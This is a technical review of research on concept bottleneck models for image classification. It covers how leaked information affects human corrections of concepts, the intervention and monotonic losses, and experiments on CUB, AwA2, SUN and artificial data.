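The copy's small advantage depends on the slot holding only 0 or 1. Many models pass on a probability instead. If the slot contained 0.9 or 0.1 before a correction and exactly 1 or 0 afterwards, a flexible f could detect a correction from the slot alone. The total loss would then be 0.325 with or without the copy, so keeping the copy would no longer improve accuracy.

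### When the encoder makes no mistakes

If the encoder always predicts C correctly, all three models have a total loss of zero. The slot and the copy always agree, and a correction never changes anything. An f that uses the slot then has the same losses as one that ignores it, so only simplicity, or some other bias in training, can determine which one is learned.

This case matters because a network can fit its training concepts perfectly and still make mistakes on new images. An f that ignores the slot would do no worse in training, but corrections would fail when a person needed them. The simplicity argument therefore matters most for encoders that have memorised their training data.

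The order of learning might help. Early in training the encoder still makes mistakes, so f can reduce L_int by using the slot. If f still uses the slot after the mistakes disappear, the finished model will respond to corrections on new images. This is plausible because Lubana and colleagues found that a network can go on relying on a feature after further training removes the reason for it. But it would be an effect of the path training took, not of a preference for the simpler final function.

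### What a copy has to cost

The two-part code of Marty and colleagues can weigh the copy's small advantage against its complexity, because it adds the length of a model's description to the length of the code for its errors. Here the length for the errors is the total loss per example multiplied by the number of examples.

Suppose the copy takes an extra 100 nats to describe, a figure invented for illustration. The copy saves about 0.00527 nats per example, so it shortens the total description only when there are more than roughly 19,000 examples. With fewer, a learner that followed the two-part code would drop the copy and use the slot-only model.

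Choosing whether to use the slot requires far less data. Even if using the slot took 100 nats more to describe than using the copy alone, the two-part code would favour using it after about 400 examples. Between 400 and 19,000 examples, the code therefore favours the model that Espinosa Zarlenga predicts. The CUB training set, with 5,994 photographs, is in this range, but the range depends on an invented description length that should not be expected to apply to real bird photographs.

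The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the copy adds only 10 nats, perhaps because a pretrained network already computes what the copy requires, it saves more than it adds above about 1,900 examples. If the copy again adds 100 nats but the encoder gets C wrong only 1% of the time, the copy saves about 0.00005 nats per example, and the total saving exceeds 100 nats only above about two million examples. A more accurate encoder therefore reduces the benefit of keeping a copy.

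A real test would need to measure how much the copy adds to the model's description length. Researchers could try Marty and colleagues' estimation method on concept-based models with and without a copy. A trained model might also keep a partial copy, since networks can shift gradually from one feature to another.

### When the missing information is related to the concept

The coins so far have been independent, but concepts in real images are often correlated. Suppose that U matches C nine times out of ten and that the encoder makes no mistakes. The most obvious residual is U itself, which is sufficient and lets f predict every label when combined with the slot. But U already reveals much of C, so the slot adds only 0.47 bits about the label given the residual. Localisation again requires one bit, because C alone provides one bit about the label.

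A residual that records only whether the two coins match satisfies both conditions exactly. On its own it reveals nothing about C, and together with C it determines U. But the encoder has to compare the coins to produce it, which is more work than recording U. The localised solution is therefore more complicated, contrary to the hypothesis.

It also responds worse to corrections. Suppose the encoder gets C wrong on a new image and uses this wrong value when it compares the coins. Before a correction, f gets C wrong but U right, because the two errors cancel out. When a person corrects C, the error in the comparison remains, so f gets U wrong. Verghese and colleagues use a residual of this kind in their October 2026 proof that sufficiency and localisation do not prevent harmful corrections. With U itself in the residual, the same correction gives the right label. In this case, a preference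 for simple functions would make the model less localised and therefore easier to correct.

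## June 2026: experiments on training with all concepts corrected

Espinosa Zarlenga ran most of his experiments on a version of CUB with 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. This version keeps seven of the 28 concept groups, which he and his colleagues drew at random for their 2025 work on MixCEM, whose code and settings he reused: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern. Wing colour is not among them, so a model can use it only through leakage. They drew the groups once and used them for every run, so results on this task depend on that one selection.

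### Which leaky models responded

The baseline was an independently trained CBM, whose label predictor f learns only from true concepts. Among the leaky models, CEMs, Probabilistic CBMs and Hybrid CBMs with a small residual gained about as much from corrections as this baseline, or more. The intervention curve stayed flat or fell for other leaky models, including joint bottleneck models with unbounded scores, Hybrid CBMs with 500 free activations, and CEMs trained without RandInt, which makes random corrections during training.

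The two kinds of CEM have the same design, so RandInt must account for the difference between them. The two kinds of Hybrid CBM differ in the size of the residual. A larger residual may matter because f learns from it faster. Nearly all the models had a linear f, in which one training step changes a species' score by an amount proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. If the free activations are of similar size, 500 of them contribute ten times as much to this sum as the 50 in the MixCEM experiments, while the 22 slots, which hold numbers between 0 and 1, may contribute very little. Extra storage space is unlikely to be the reason, because even 50 free activations are more than enough to encode 200 species.

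With all 112 concepts, every model responded to corrections, including those that had not responded with 22. But the CEM without RandInt gained very little, and the other models in its group also gained less than the independent CBM. Leakage therefore reduced the benefit of corrections most when the concepts were incomplete, which is also when a model can gain the most from leakage.

### Adding the loss

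Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int, the label loss with every concept corrected, to each model's usual loss. He gave L_int a weight of 0, 1, 5 or 10 and changed nothing else. For each model, he picked the weight that gave the largest area under the intervention curve on validation images. On the 22-concept task, the chosen weight was 5 for Hybrid CBMs and CEMs and 10 for most other models. Ten was the highest weight he tried, so a higher one might have worked better.

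In models whose slots hold values between 0 and 1, the training program wrote the true value, 0 or 1, into each slot. In models with unbounded scores, it wrote +5 for "present" and −5 for "absent".

He tested six kinds of model that had responded poorly: joint CBMs with bounded and with unbounded scores, post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual, Hybrid CBMs with 500 free activations, and CEMs without RandInt. All six responded better with L_int, often with no loss of label or concept accuracy. The result for the large Hybrid CBM is the most surprising, because RandInt had failed to make Hybrid CBMs respond well in 2022.

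The two-coin example, in which f can read the concept from its slot or from a copy in the residual, suggests why L_int might succeed where RandInt failed. If RandInt corrects the slot in a quarter of the training examples, using the slot lowers the loss by 0.06 nats per example compared with using the copy. With L_int at a weight of 5, the difference is 1.44 nats. Part of this increase comes from the larger total weight, but the incentive is still about four times as strong per unit of weight. Because the incentive is to predict labels accurately, it would work even on a network with no preference for simple functions.

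### A Hybrid CBM against an independent CBM

Espinosa Zarlenga compared the Hybrid CBM with 500 free activations and an L_int weight of 5 with the independent CBM on the 22-concept task.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The two models predicted concepts about equally well, but the Hybrid CBM identified far more birds. The area under its intervention curve was also larger. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all concepts corrected, so it must have been using information beyond the 22 concepts.

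The 26-point lead in species accuracy comes from the residual, with little contribution from L_int. In the 2025 experiments on the 22-concept task, a Hybrid CBM with 50 free activations reached 72.1% without L_int, and an ordinary network reached 71.4%. L_int made the model respond to corrections, with no apparent loss of accuracy.

He also checked whether the two label predictors used the concepts in similar ways. For each species, he took the five largest weights in each f and counted how many belonged to the same concepts. The average overlap was 4.31 out of five, not significantly different from the 4.45 between two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without L_int, the Hybrid CBM's overlap with the independent CBM was only 2.01. The pattern was similar for other numbers of top weights, except those so large that even random selections would overlap heavily.

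An overlap of 4.31 is far above chance. Five inputs drawn at random from the Hybrid CBM's 522 would include about 0.05 of the independent CBM's top five on average, and five drawn from its 22 concept slots alone would include about 1.1. L_int evidently led f to give its largest weights to the same concepts as the independent CBM.

This similarity is expected, because f receives true concept values when the program computes L_int, just as the label predictor of an independent CBM does. Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of L_int as its weight goes to infinity. This is right for an ordinary bottleneck, but the f of a Hybrid CBM also receives the residual, however large the weight is.

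The overlap is also weak evidence of how much the residual influences the answer. A slot can vary only between 0 and 1, while a free activation is unbounded, so a smaller weight on a free activation can have a larger effect. The effects of hundreds of small weights can also add up. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that if the independent CBM counts as interpretable, a leaky model with such similar weights should too. The weights show that the Hybrid CBM uses its concepts sensibly, but this is a weaker property than having an answer that follows from the predicted concepts alone, as the independent model's does.

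### A network trained without a concept loss

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga removed the concept loss and trained with only the label loss and L_int. He took an ordinary network with the same layers as the large Hybrid CBM, chose 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer and assigned one concept to each. To compute L_int, the program overwrote the 22 neurons with the true concept values and left the other neurons unchanged.

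After training, the network responded to corrections. Its chosen neurons had also come to match their concepts, with an average AUC of 80.79%. Chance is 50%, and the Hybrid CBM with a concept loss reached 93.65%.

Training without a concept loss still uses concept labels, because L_int needs them. But L_int can't train the chosen neurons directly, because it replaces their values with the true ones, so its gradient never reaches them. Only f ties a particular neuron to a particular concept, by using the same weights for the neuron's own value and for the true value.

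This sharing can align the neurons. Let w_si be the weight that f gives to neuron i in the score for species s, and p_s the probability it assigns to that species. If the true species is y, the slope of the label loss with respect to the neuron's activation hᵢ is

Σₛ p_s w_si − w_yi.

Training therefore raises the neuron's activation when its weight for the true species is above its average weight across all species, where each species counts in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it.

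Suppose only the first of two species has a striped tail. Through L_int, f learns from the true values to give "striped tail" a weight of +2 for the first species and −2 for the second. The network then sees a photograph of the first species and gives each species a probability of one half. The average weight is 0, so the slope is −2 and training raises the activation. On a photograph of the second species, the slope is +2 and training lowers it. The neuron becomes a detector of striped tails, or at least of the species that has them, although no loss compares it with the concept.

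The same formula suggests why the match was only partial. Once the network can use the other neurons to give the first species a probability of 0.99, the average weight is 1.96 and the slope is only −0.04. Training then barely changes the chosen neuron, even if it still represents the concept badly.

Espinosa Zarlenga treats the 80.79% AUC as a sign of localisation. It shows that each chosen neuron holds information about its concept, but localisation also requires that neuron to add information that the rest of the representation lacks. The other neurons could predict striped tails even better than the chosen one without changing the AUC. Training a classifier to predict the concepts from the other neurons alone would test this directly.

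The 2025 MixCEM paper had reported a similar result in an appendix. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained MixCEMs on a quarter of the 22-concept training set, about 1,200 photographs, with concept-loss weights from 0 to 5. Corrections raised accuracy substantially at every weight, on both normal and noisy images. Concept AUC fell when the weight was too low, and label accuracy before corrections fell when it was too high. They recommended a weight between 1 and 2.5, so the concept loss was still useful even though the model could respond to corrections without it.

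The MixCEM result is weaker evidence about simplicity than the June 2026 result. MixCEM's extra loss leaves out the residual, so f can lower that loss only by using the concepts. The network trained in June 2026 could have lowered L_int by identifying the species from its other neurons, but it also learned to use the 22 overwritten ones. This needs more explanation, although mistakes in the other neurons would be enough to explain it.

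### Four further datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the main tests on four more tasks.

| Task | Classes | Concepts | Source of the concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CUB | 200 bird species | 312 | one profile per species |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 kinds of object | 143 | the CLIP model's score for each image |
| Reduced AwA2 | 50 animals | 9 of 85 | one profile per animal |
| SUN | 717 kinds of scene | 102 | one profile per scene type |

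As before, adding L_int made the Hybrid CBMs and other models that keep leaked information after a correction respond strongly to corrections. The full CUB set is complete but includes many noisy concepts, so the result does not depend on clean labels.

On reduced AwA2, joint CBMs with scores between 0 and 1, trained with L_int, were more accurate than independent CBMs before any corrections, but their accuracy fell as the experimenter corrected concepts. The dataset's nine concepts are black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary, which leave out much of what distinguishes its 50 animals. Each correction erases leaked information, and L_int can't prevent this because the models have no residual where the encoder could put that information instead.

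SUN has only about 20 photographs per class, which created a different problem. A residual can memorise that few and then give the right label in training whatever the slots contain. The label loss and L_int are then both close to zero, so neither trains f to use the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore trained models both with and without 75% dropout on the residual. The dropout was meant to prevent memorisation and push f towards the concepts. It sets each free activation to zero with probability 0.75 at every training step, so on average only about 25 of the 100 remain, and the set changes each time.

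Dropout would be unnecessary in this case if a preference for simple functions were enough to make f use the slots. Dropout makes the residual unreliable, so using the slots improves accuracy again. The SUN models trained with dropout are therefore evidence that the training method is useful, but not that simplicity made f use the concepts.

### Corrections that give away the species

These results are also hard to interpret because all images of a class have the same concept values in every task except CIFAR-10, so each correction gives the model information about the label.

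We can roughly estimate how much these hints reveal. If several species share a concept profile, a classifier that knows only the profile can only guess among them. When all species are equally common, its best accuracy is therefore the number of distinct profiles divided by the number of species. In the 2023 IntCEM experiments, an independent CBM reached 69.5% accuracy on a 22-concept version of CUB with all concepts corrected. If its f was close to the best possible, the 200 species had about 139 distinct profiles, and full correction would narrow most birds down to one species or a few.

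With hints this strong, f can gain a lot of accuracy by using the slots while the encoder still makes mistakes, and the intervention curve rises whether or not the model has learned anything about bills. The hints also affect the network that has no concept loss. A neuron that is active for the right group of species matches the concept, even if it responds to the background or the shape of the head.

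CIFAR-10 avoids part of this problem because two photographs of cats can have different concept values. But the 2025 study used CLIP to produce those values, scoring how well each photograph matched each concept's description and labelling the top half "present". A classifier that used only these labels was highly accurate, so a correction on CIFAR-10 also passes on information from CLIP, a stronger model.

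In a later experiment with CUB annotations for individual photographs, Verghese and colleagues trained Hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 concepts. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. L_int therefore works without species profiles, but the remaining benefit from corrections was tiny. This fits the idea that hints about the species cause much of the rise in the usual CUB curves. The comparison with those curves is imperfect, however, because the individual annotations are also noisier and the models and concept sets were different.

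### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Several causes could explain the results so far. Under L_int, f can predict more accurately by using the slots, and species profiles increase this advantage. The shared f can also align neurons with concepts. A preference for simple functions may add to these effects or contribute nothing. To test this, an experiment would need to vary the strength of that preference while keeping L_int and the quality of the concept predictions fixed.

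A suitable task could use drawings of shapes with three independent yes/no attributes: striped, large and tilted. The label is "yes" if at least two are true, and the model receives "striped" and "large" as concepts. Drawings with the same label can have different concept values, so correcting a concept doesn't by itself reveal the label. The residual needs to hold only "tilted", but it may also hold copies of the other two.

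The experimenters would train Hybrid CBMs with the same L_int weight but different activation functions in the encoder, some favouring smooth functions and others rapidly changing ones. They would sample networks with random parameters, as Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did, to measure how strong each design's preference was before training. Changing the activation function can also change how accurately the encoder predicts concepts, so the experimenters should set the error rate themselves, for example by supplying slot values with a known share of mistakes.

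The most informative condition is training with only correct concept values in the slots, because f can then be equally accurate whether it uses the slots or copies in the residual. After training, the experimenters would put wrong values in the slots, correct them, and record whether the predicted label improved. They could also keep the slots from one drawing and take the residual from another that differs only in "striped" and "large". If the predicted label changed, f must be using a copy.

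If Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis is right, networks with a stronger preference for simple functions should rely less on copies and respond better to corrections. If accuracy explains his results, changing the activation function should make little difference. In that case, adding mistakes to the slots during training should make f use the slots less exclusively when it can't distinguish corrections from predictions, but f should still use them more than an uncorrected copy.

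A second comparison could vary how many extra weights are needed to copy a concept into the residual. In a Hybrid CBM, the slots and the residual come from the same encoder, so once the encoder has recognised stripes, copying that information takes only a few more weights. If separate encoders produced the slots and the residual, the second would also have to learn to recognise stripes. A preference for simple functions should then reduce copying more with separate encoders than with a shared one.

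The other two explanations need their own controls:

- **Shared label predictor.** Train the network without a concept loss again, but use one f for predicted values and another for true ones. Nothing would then tie each neuron to its assigned concept. If the match falls to chance, the shared f was responsible for it.
- **Hints about the species.** On CUB, shuffle the concept profiles among the species, so that a crow might have the profile of a gull. The profiles would identify the species as well as before but no longer describe the birds. If full correction raised accuracy just as much, the rise would be no evidence that the model had learned what the concepts mean.

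Verghese and colleagues already varied the weight of L_int and the importance of the missing concepts across thousands of models on an artificial task. But their encoder and label predictor are both linear, so the models can only compute linear functions, not more complex ones. A nonlinear encoder with an adjustable activation function would allow the complexity of the functions to vary too.

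## October 2026: corrections that make predictions worse

L_int measures the label loss with every concept corrected, which is the right end of a model's intervention curve. In practice, few people will correct every concept. A birdwatcher faced with 50 concepts is more likely to fix the two or three that look wrong and leave the rest as predicted. In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues studied these partly corrected states and found that a model trained with L_int usually predicts worse in some of them than with no corrections at all.

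### Partial harm and endpoint harm

Intervention harm is the increase in label loss that comes from correcting a set S of concepts:

η(S) = label loss after correcting S − label loss before any correction.

Both losses are averages over images. If correcting the wing colour raises the average loss from 1.20 to 1.25, the harm is 0.05. A negative harm means the correction helped. Harm is partial if S leaves out at least one concept, and endpoint if S contains them all. For a single set S, harm is Laguna and colleagues' intervenability measure with the sign reversed.

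A model can have partial harm without endpoint harm if its errors cancel out. Suppose a photograph shows a Le Conte's sparrow whose throat happens to be white. The label predictor f adds the scores for "yellow nape" and "yellow breast", subtracts the score for "white throat", and predicts "Le Conte's" if the result is positive. All three concepts are present, but the encoder gives them only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The sum is 0.5, so the answer is right. If the birdwatcher corrects only the throat, the sum becomes 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, and the answer changes to "Savannah". With all three corrected, the sum is 1 and the answer is right again. L_int depends only on the sum with all three corrected, so it does not penalize the wrong answer in between.

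### The exclusive-or example

Two conditions, sufficiency and localisation, define benign leakage. Verghese and colleagues also proved that a model can satisfy localisation exactly and come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, yet correcting its concept can still raise the squared error by any amount.

As in the earlier two-coin example, C is the only concept and U is an independent hidden factor. Here the label is a number, Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. With b = 2, the four possible labels are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p = 10%.

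The residual stores the exclusive-or of the predicted concept and the hidden factor, R = Ĉ ⊕ U, which is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. The label predictor can therefore recover U by comparing R with the concept slot. If the slot contains 1 and R is 1, for example, U must be 0. The predicted label is

f = slot + b × (slot ⊕ R).

Before any correction, f always recovers U correctly, because the slot still holds the value that the encoder used to compute R. Its only possible error is in C, which puts the predicted label off by 1. A correction fixes C but leaves R unchanged, so f compares R with a different slot value, gets the wrong U, and predicts a label that is off by b. The table lists every case in which the encoder makes a mistake.

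| True C | U | True label | Predicted C | R | Label before correction | Label after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the encoder is right, the correction changes nothing and the label is right too. The average squared error is therefore 0.1 × 1² = 0.1 before the correction and 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 after it. In general, the error rises from p to b²p, so the harm is (b² − 1)p.

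Localisation holds exactly. R is independent of Ĉ, so the slot adds one full bit about the label given R, the same amount that the true concept provides. Sufficiency holds only approximately. Given the true concept, the image provides one more bit about the label, but the encoder's mistakes make R an unreliable record of U, so R falls short of that bit by 0.47 bits when p is 10%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. The proof sets p very small to get close to sufficiency, then sets b large enough for the harm to exceed any chosen number.

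### What the theorem establishes

The harm grows without limit because the scale of the label does. Verghese and colleagues don't compare the harm with the label's variance, but the calculation is short. The variance of Y is (1 + b²)/4, so as a share of the variance the harm is

4p × (b² − 1)/(b² + 1),

which is always below 4p. With b = 2 and p = 10%, it is 24%. At p = 0.1%, where the residual is nearly sufficient, the share stays below 0.4% however large b is. In this example, then, a model can't be nearly sufficient and also suffer a large harm relative to the spread of its labels. If one counts wrong labels instead of squared errors, there is no harm at all, since the label is wrong 10% of the time both before and after the correction.

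Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes such errors more heavily. Before corrections, f can rely completely on its value for U, so training pushes it towards certainty. Suppose it gives that value a probability of 0.999 and gives the slot's value for C a probability of 0.9. When a correction makes it wrong about U, the error adds ln 1000, or about 6.9, to the loss on that example. With p at 10%, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.80, and it would rise further if f were even more certain. Corrections can therefore seriously harm a classifier without any change in the scale of its labels.

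Training on L_int would favour storing U itself in R. The lowest possible label loss before corrections would be the same as with the exclusive-or, but L_int could fall to zero because C and U together determine the label. With the exclusive-or, L_int is at least b²p(1 − p) for any f, which is 0.36 here. The safer residual, U, is exactly sufficient but, like the slot-only model in the two-coin example, misses localisation by 0.47 bits. The harmful residual, the exclusive-or, satisfies localisation exactly but falls short of sufficiency by 0.47 bits.

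The example has only one concept, so its only correction is the full one, and the harm it demonstrates is endpoint harm, which L_int is meant to reduce. The theorem therefore can't show that L_int leaves partial harm behind, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

Espinosa Zarlenga had acknowledged in June that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, and the theorem gives a worked example. Measuring sufficiency and localisation is therefore not enough to certify that a model is safe to correct, even if someone found a way to measure them in a large network.

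### A loss for each correction

If no further correction ever raised the average label loss, no partial or full correction could be harmful. Verghese and colleagues turned this requirement into the monotonic loss. It compares the label loss with a set S corrected and the label loss after one more correction, i:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss with S and i corrected − loss with S corrected).

The average is over images and choices of S and i. Each correction contributes the amount by which it raises the loss on an image, or zero if it lowers the loss.

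With 50 concepts there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ such choices, so the training program samples five for each batch of images. For each choice, it draws the number of concepts already corrected, from 0 to 49 with equal probability. It then shuffles the concepts, corrects that many from the front of the list, and takes the next one as i. Concept i is therefore as likely to be the first correction as the last.

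L_mono does not train the concept predictions directly. The program treats them as constants when it computes the gradient of this loss, which people call a stopped gradient. Otherwise the encoder could lower the penalty by predicting the concepts less accurately. The penalty can still change the residual and f. The full training loss is

label loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × L_int + λ_mono × L_mono,

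divided by the sum of the weights.

L_mono penalizes each image separately, even when a correction helps on average. If correcting "striped breast" lowers the loss by 0.3 on nine images and raises it by 0.1 on a tenth, the average loss falls by 0.26, but L_mono is still 0.01. Even with the stopped gradient, a model can also lower L_mono without making better use of corrections. It can respond less to all of them, or start from a worse prediction, which leaves corrections less room to increase the loss.

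### 10,500 artificial models

Verghese and colleagues first experimented on artificial data, where they controlled how much the concepts left out. Each example had 5 known concepts and 2 to 15 hidden ones, all with continuous values. The input was 64 noisy mixtures of these values. The label was "yes" if a weighted sum of the known and hidden concepts, plus noise, exceeded zero. A parameter ω, from 0.1 to 0.9, set the relative weight of the hidden concepts.

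The researchers built 10,500 Hybrid CBMs, each with a linear encoder, a linear f and five free activations in R. They varied the number and importance of the hidden concepts, the correlations among concepts, the weights of the two losses, the stopped gradient and the random seed. With only five concepts, the researchers could test all 32 sets of corrections and all 120 orders of making them.

Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. L_int made endpoint harm negative on average, but partial harm remained. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the maximum partial harm by up to 99.7%. L_mono alone was less effective than L_int at reducing endpoint harm.

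A one-standard-deviation increase in the importance of the hidden concepts (ω) was associated with increases of 0.37 standard deviations in endpoint harm and 0.24 in the share of harmful orders. ω had no detectable relation to the maximum partial harm. The link between incompleteness and harm therefore depends on the measure of harm.

At moderate weights, the two losses changed label accuracy by at most 0.043 percentage points. Concept predictions became less accurate when the researchers let L_mono train them, and stopping the gradient mostly prevented this. Sampling more than five corrections per batch brought little further benefit.

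### Eighty concept sets on CUB

On the CUB bird photographs, Verghese and colleagues used the attributes annotators had marked for each image. They created 210 sets of 50 attributes and scored how incomplete each set was. The score is the loss of a linear classifier that receives the 50 true values, divided by the loss of one that uses only how common each species is. They picked 80 sets across the range of scores, from 0.60 to 0.86, so even the most complete set left much of the uncertainty about the species unresolved.

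A frozen CLIP model turned each photograph into 512 numbers. For every concept set, the researchers used those numbers to train three linear Hybrid CBMs, each with 32 free activations. The first used neither L_int nor L_mono, the second used L_int at a weight of 1, and the third added L_mono at a weight of 100. They couldn't test all 2⁵⁰ sets of corrections, so they applied corrections to every model in the same 512 random orders.

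L_int reduced average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state on the way.

| Measure | L_int alone | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a harmful intermediate state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Mean maximum partial harm | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Label accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

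The two losses did not reduce label accuracy, which was 77.94% with neither. But L_int raised concept error by about 10%, from 0.1410 with neither loss. Adding L_mono undid roughly two thirds of that increase.

An order counts as harmful if the average loss in any one of its 49 intermediate states exceeds the starting loss by more than 0.00000001, so harmful states could be rare even though 91.2% of orders are harmful. If each state had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, about 92% of orders would contain at least one, although real states in the same order are not independent. The increases are also small. The worst of some 25,000 states per model raises the loss by 0.0054, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct species across images by about 0.5% in relative terms.

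On CUB, harm did increase with incompleteness, this time on all three measures. The associations were modest, from 0.08 standard deviations for maximum partial harm to 0.19 for the share of harmful orders.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that f learns how the predicted concepts and the residual vary together, including in their errors, and that a correction breaks this relationship by changing the concepts but not the residual. The exclusive-or example is an extreme case. Correcting one of several related concepts can have the same effect, even if the concept set is complete. On CUB, a model might receive the true value for "red wings" while its scores for the other wing colours stay the same, a combination that may never have occurred in training. L_mono trains f on such combinations. The researchers acknowledge that some of these combinations may be implausible and that a real user would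 not choose corrections at random.

### How an average curve can hide harmful orders

June's intervention curves rose steadily for Hybrid CBMs trained with L_int, and October's results are consistent with them. Suppose a model has two concepts. Correcting only the first lowers the average loss by 0.3, correcting only the second raises it by 0.1, and correcting both lowers it by 0.4. After one randomly chosen correction, the loss is 0.1 lower on average, and after both it is 0.4 lower. The average improves at each step, even though one of the two orders starts with a correction that raises the loss.

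The June curves also plot accuracy, which can stay the same or rise while the loss gets worse. For example, if a model still picks the right species but gives it a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the loss increases while accuracy stays the same.

The experiments differed in several other ways as well:

| | June 2026, main CUB task | October 2026, CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 22, one profile per species | 50, marked for each photograph |
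| Unit of correction | a whole group, such as bill shape | one attribute |
| Image network | ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | frozen CLIP with a linear layer |
| Free activations | 500 | 32 |
| Weight of L_int | 5 | 1 |
| Measure | average accuracy | average loss in each state |

Most of these differences make harm easier to find in October. In June, every correction supplied part of the species profile, correcting whole groups avoided many contradictory combinations, and L_int had a larger weight. A higher weight might reduce partial harm on CUB, although the artificial models retained some even with weights of up to 1,000.

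### Correcting the residual along with the concepts

L_mono trains the model to work with a residual that stays fixed. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) instead lets a correction change the residual. Its model, Res-SCBM, extends the Stochastic CBM by modelling the residual variables and the concepts with one multivariate normal distribution. Correcting a concept therefore shifts the scores of the residual variables and other concepts that vary with it. The model then turns the scores into random 0/1 values and passes them to f. Marcou and colleagues also trained it with a version of L_int that updates the residual before computing the label loss.

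In principle, such an update could repair the exclusive-or example. R equals the predicted concept and should change with it when U is 0, but should change in the opposite direction when U is 1. A Res-SCBM could learn both relationships because it computes a separate covariance matrix for each image. With a single covariance for all images, the two relationships would cancel out over the whole dataset, so the covariance would be zero and the update would do nothing.

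Marcou and colleagues tested the model with 20 residual variables on the 22-concept version of CUB and the nine-concept version of AwA2, the set of animal photographs. The table gives label accuracy before corrections.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with 0/1 concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
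| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual recovered the accuracy that the strict bottlenecks lost, and corrections also worked. On the reduced CUB set, the Res-SCBM exceeded 90% accuracy with every concept corrected, close to the CEM, and did better than the CEM after only a few corrections. The true concept values alone gave 84.9%, so the Res-SCBM must have combined them with other information. A classifier can reach 84.9% only if the 200 species have at least about 170 distinct concept profiles. Full correction therefore reveals even more about the species than the rough estimate of 139 profiles from the 2023 results suggested.

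The effect of L_int was clearest with a large residual. With 500 residual variables and no L_int, accuracy on the reduced CUB set hardly changed as the researchers corrected concepts. With L_int, it rose about as much as in the model with 20 residual variables. Concept predictions were similarly accurate in all these models, so the difference came from how f used the predictions. This agrees with June's result for large Hybrid CBMs, which have a different kind of residual.

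It is less clear that updating the residual helped, because Marcou and colleagues did not compare the Res-SCBM with an otherwise identical model whose residual stays fixed, or with a Hybrid CBM trained on L_int. They also note that the covariance between concepts and residual may be small for any given image, in which case a correction barely changes R. They report only average curves for concepts corrected in random order, so a Res-SCBM might still predict worse after some partial corrections, and wrong adjustments to the residual could even add to these cases.

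### Lower harm from a worse start

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) soon challenged the monotonic loss in *When Lower Harm Misleads*. They point out that harm is measured relative to a model's own starting loss. Suppose one model starts at a loss of 1.00, and its worst partial correction raises that to 1.02. A second model starts at 1.03, and corrections never raise its loss. The second model has no harm, but it starts with a higher loss than the first model has at its worst.

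To test whether this happened on CUB, Lai and colleagues followed the October procedure to generate 80 new concept sets and retrained the models. They confirmed the original result. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the share of harmful orders by 39.5 percentage points, compared with 39.9 in October, and lowered the maximum partial harm in all 80 sets. But they also compared the label losses, which Verghese and colleagues had not reported. The loss was higher with L_mono in all 80 sets, whether none, some or all of the concepts were corrected.

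The average increase was 0.0049 before any correction, 0.0047 after partial correction and 0.0054 after full correction. These figures are adjusted to match each model's confidence to how often it is right. Without that adjustment, the gap was about 0.011. L_mono reduced the maximum partial harm by 0.0039, which is less than the 0.0049 increase before correction, so the worse start could account for the whole reduction.

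The models with L_mono also responded much less to corrections. Lai and colleagues took the models trained only on L_int and multiplied the effect of every correction by a constant, typically about 0.13. Rescaling gave the same maximum partial harm as L_mono, with a lower loss before, during and after correction. But fewer orders had a harmful state with L_mono (45%) than with the rescaled models (61%).

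Part of the problem may be that L_mono calculates its penalty for each image separately, so it can penalise corrections that lower the average loss. After training, such corrections accounted for 83% of the remaining penalty on the training images. With L_mono weighted at 1 and 3, the loss after partial corrections did not increase, but the reduction in harm was only 10% and 28% of that achieved at a weight of 100. Weights of 10 and above increased the loss.

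The extra loss is about as small as the harm that L_mono removes, and accuracy barely changed, so these results don't make the models trained with L_mono bad classifiers. The 80 sets also share the same photographs and CLIP features, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across 80 independent experiments would be. Still, the comparison removes the main reason for preferring the models trained with L_mono. L_mono made corrections less likely to raise the loss, but the corrected predictions were no better than those of the models trained without it.

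Lai and colleagues found a related pattern in breast ultrasound, where the concepts were features such as a lesion's shape and margin. They trained some models on the average label loss over an image's possible corrections and others on the highest loss. To compare the models' responses fairly, they gave both the same starting prediction. In all 21 combinations of training and test data, training on the highest loss reduced harm but reduced the benefit of helpful corrections by more. On one dataset, harm fell by 0.039 and the benefit by 0.073.

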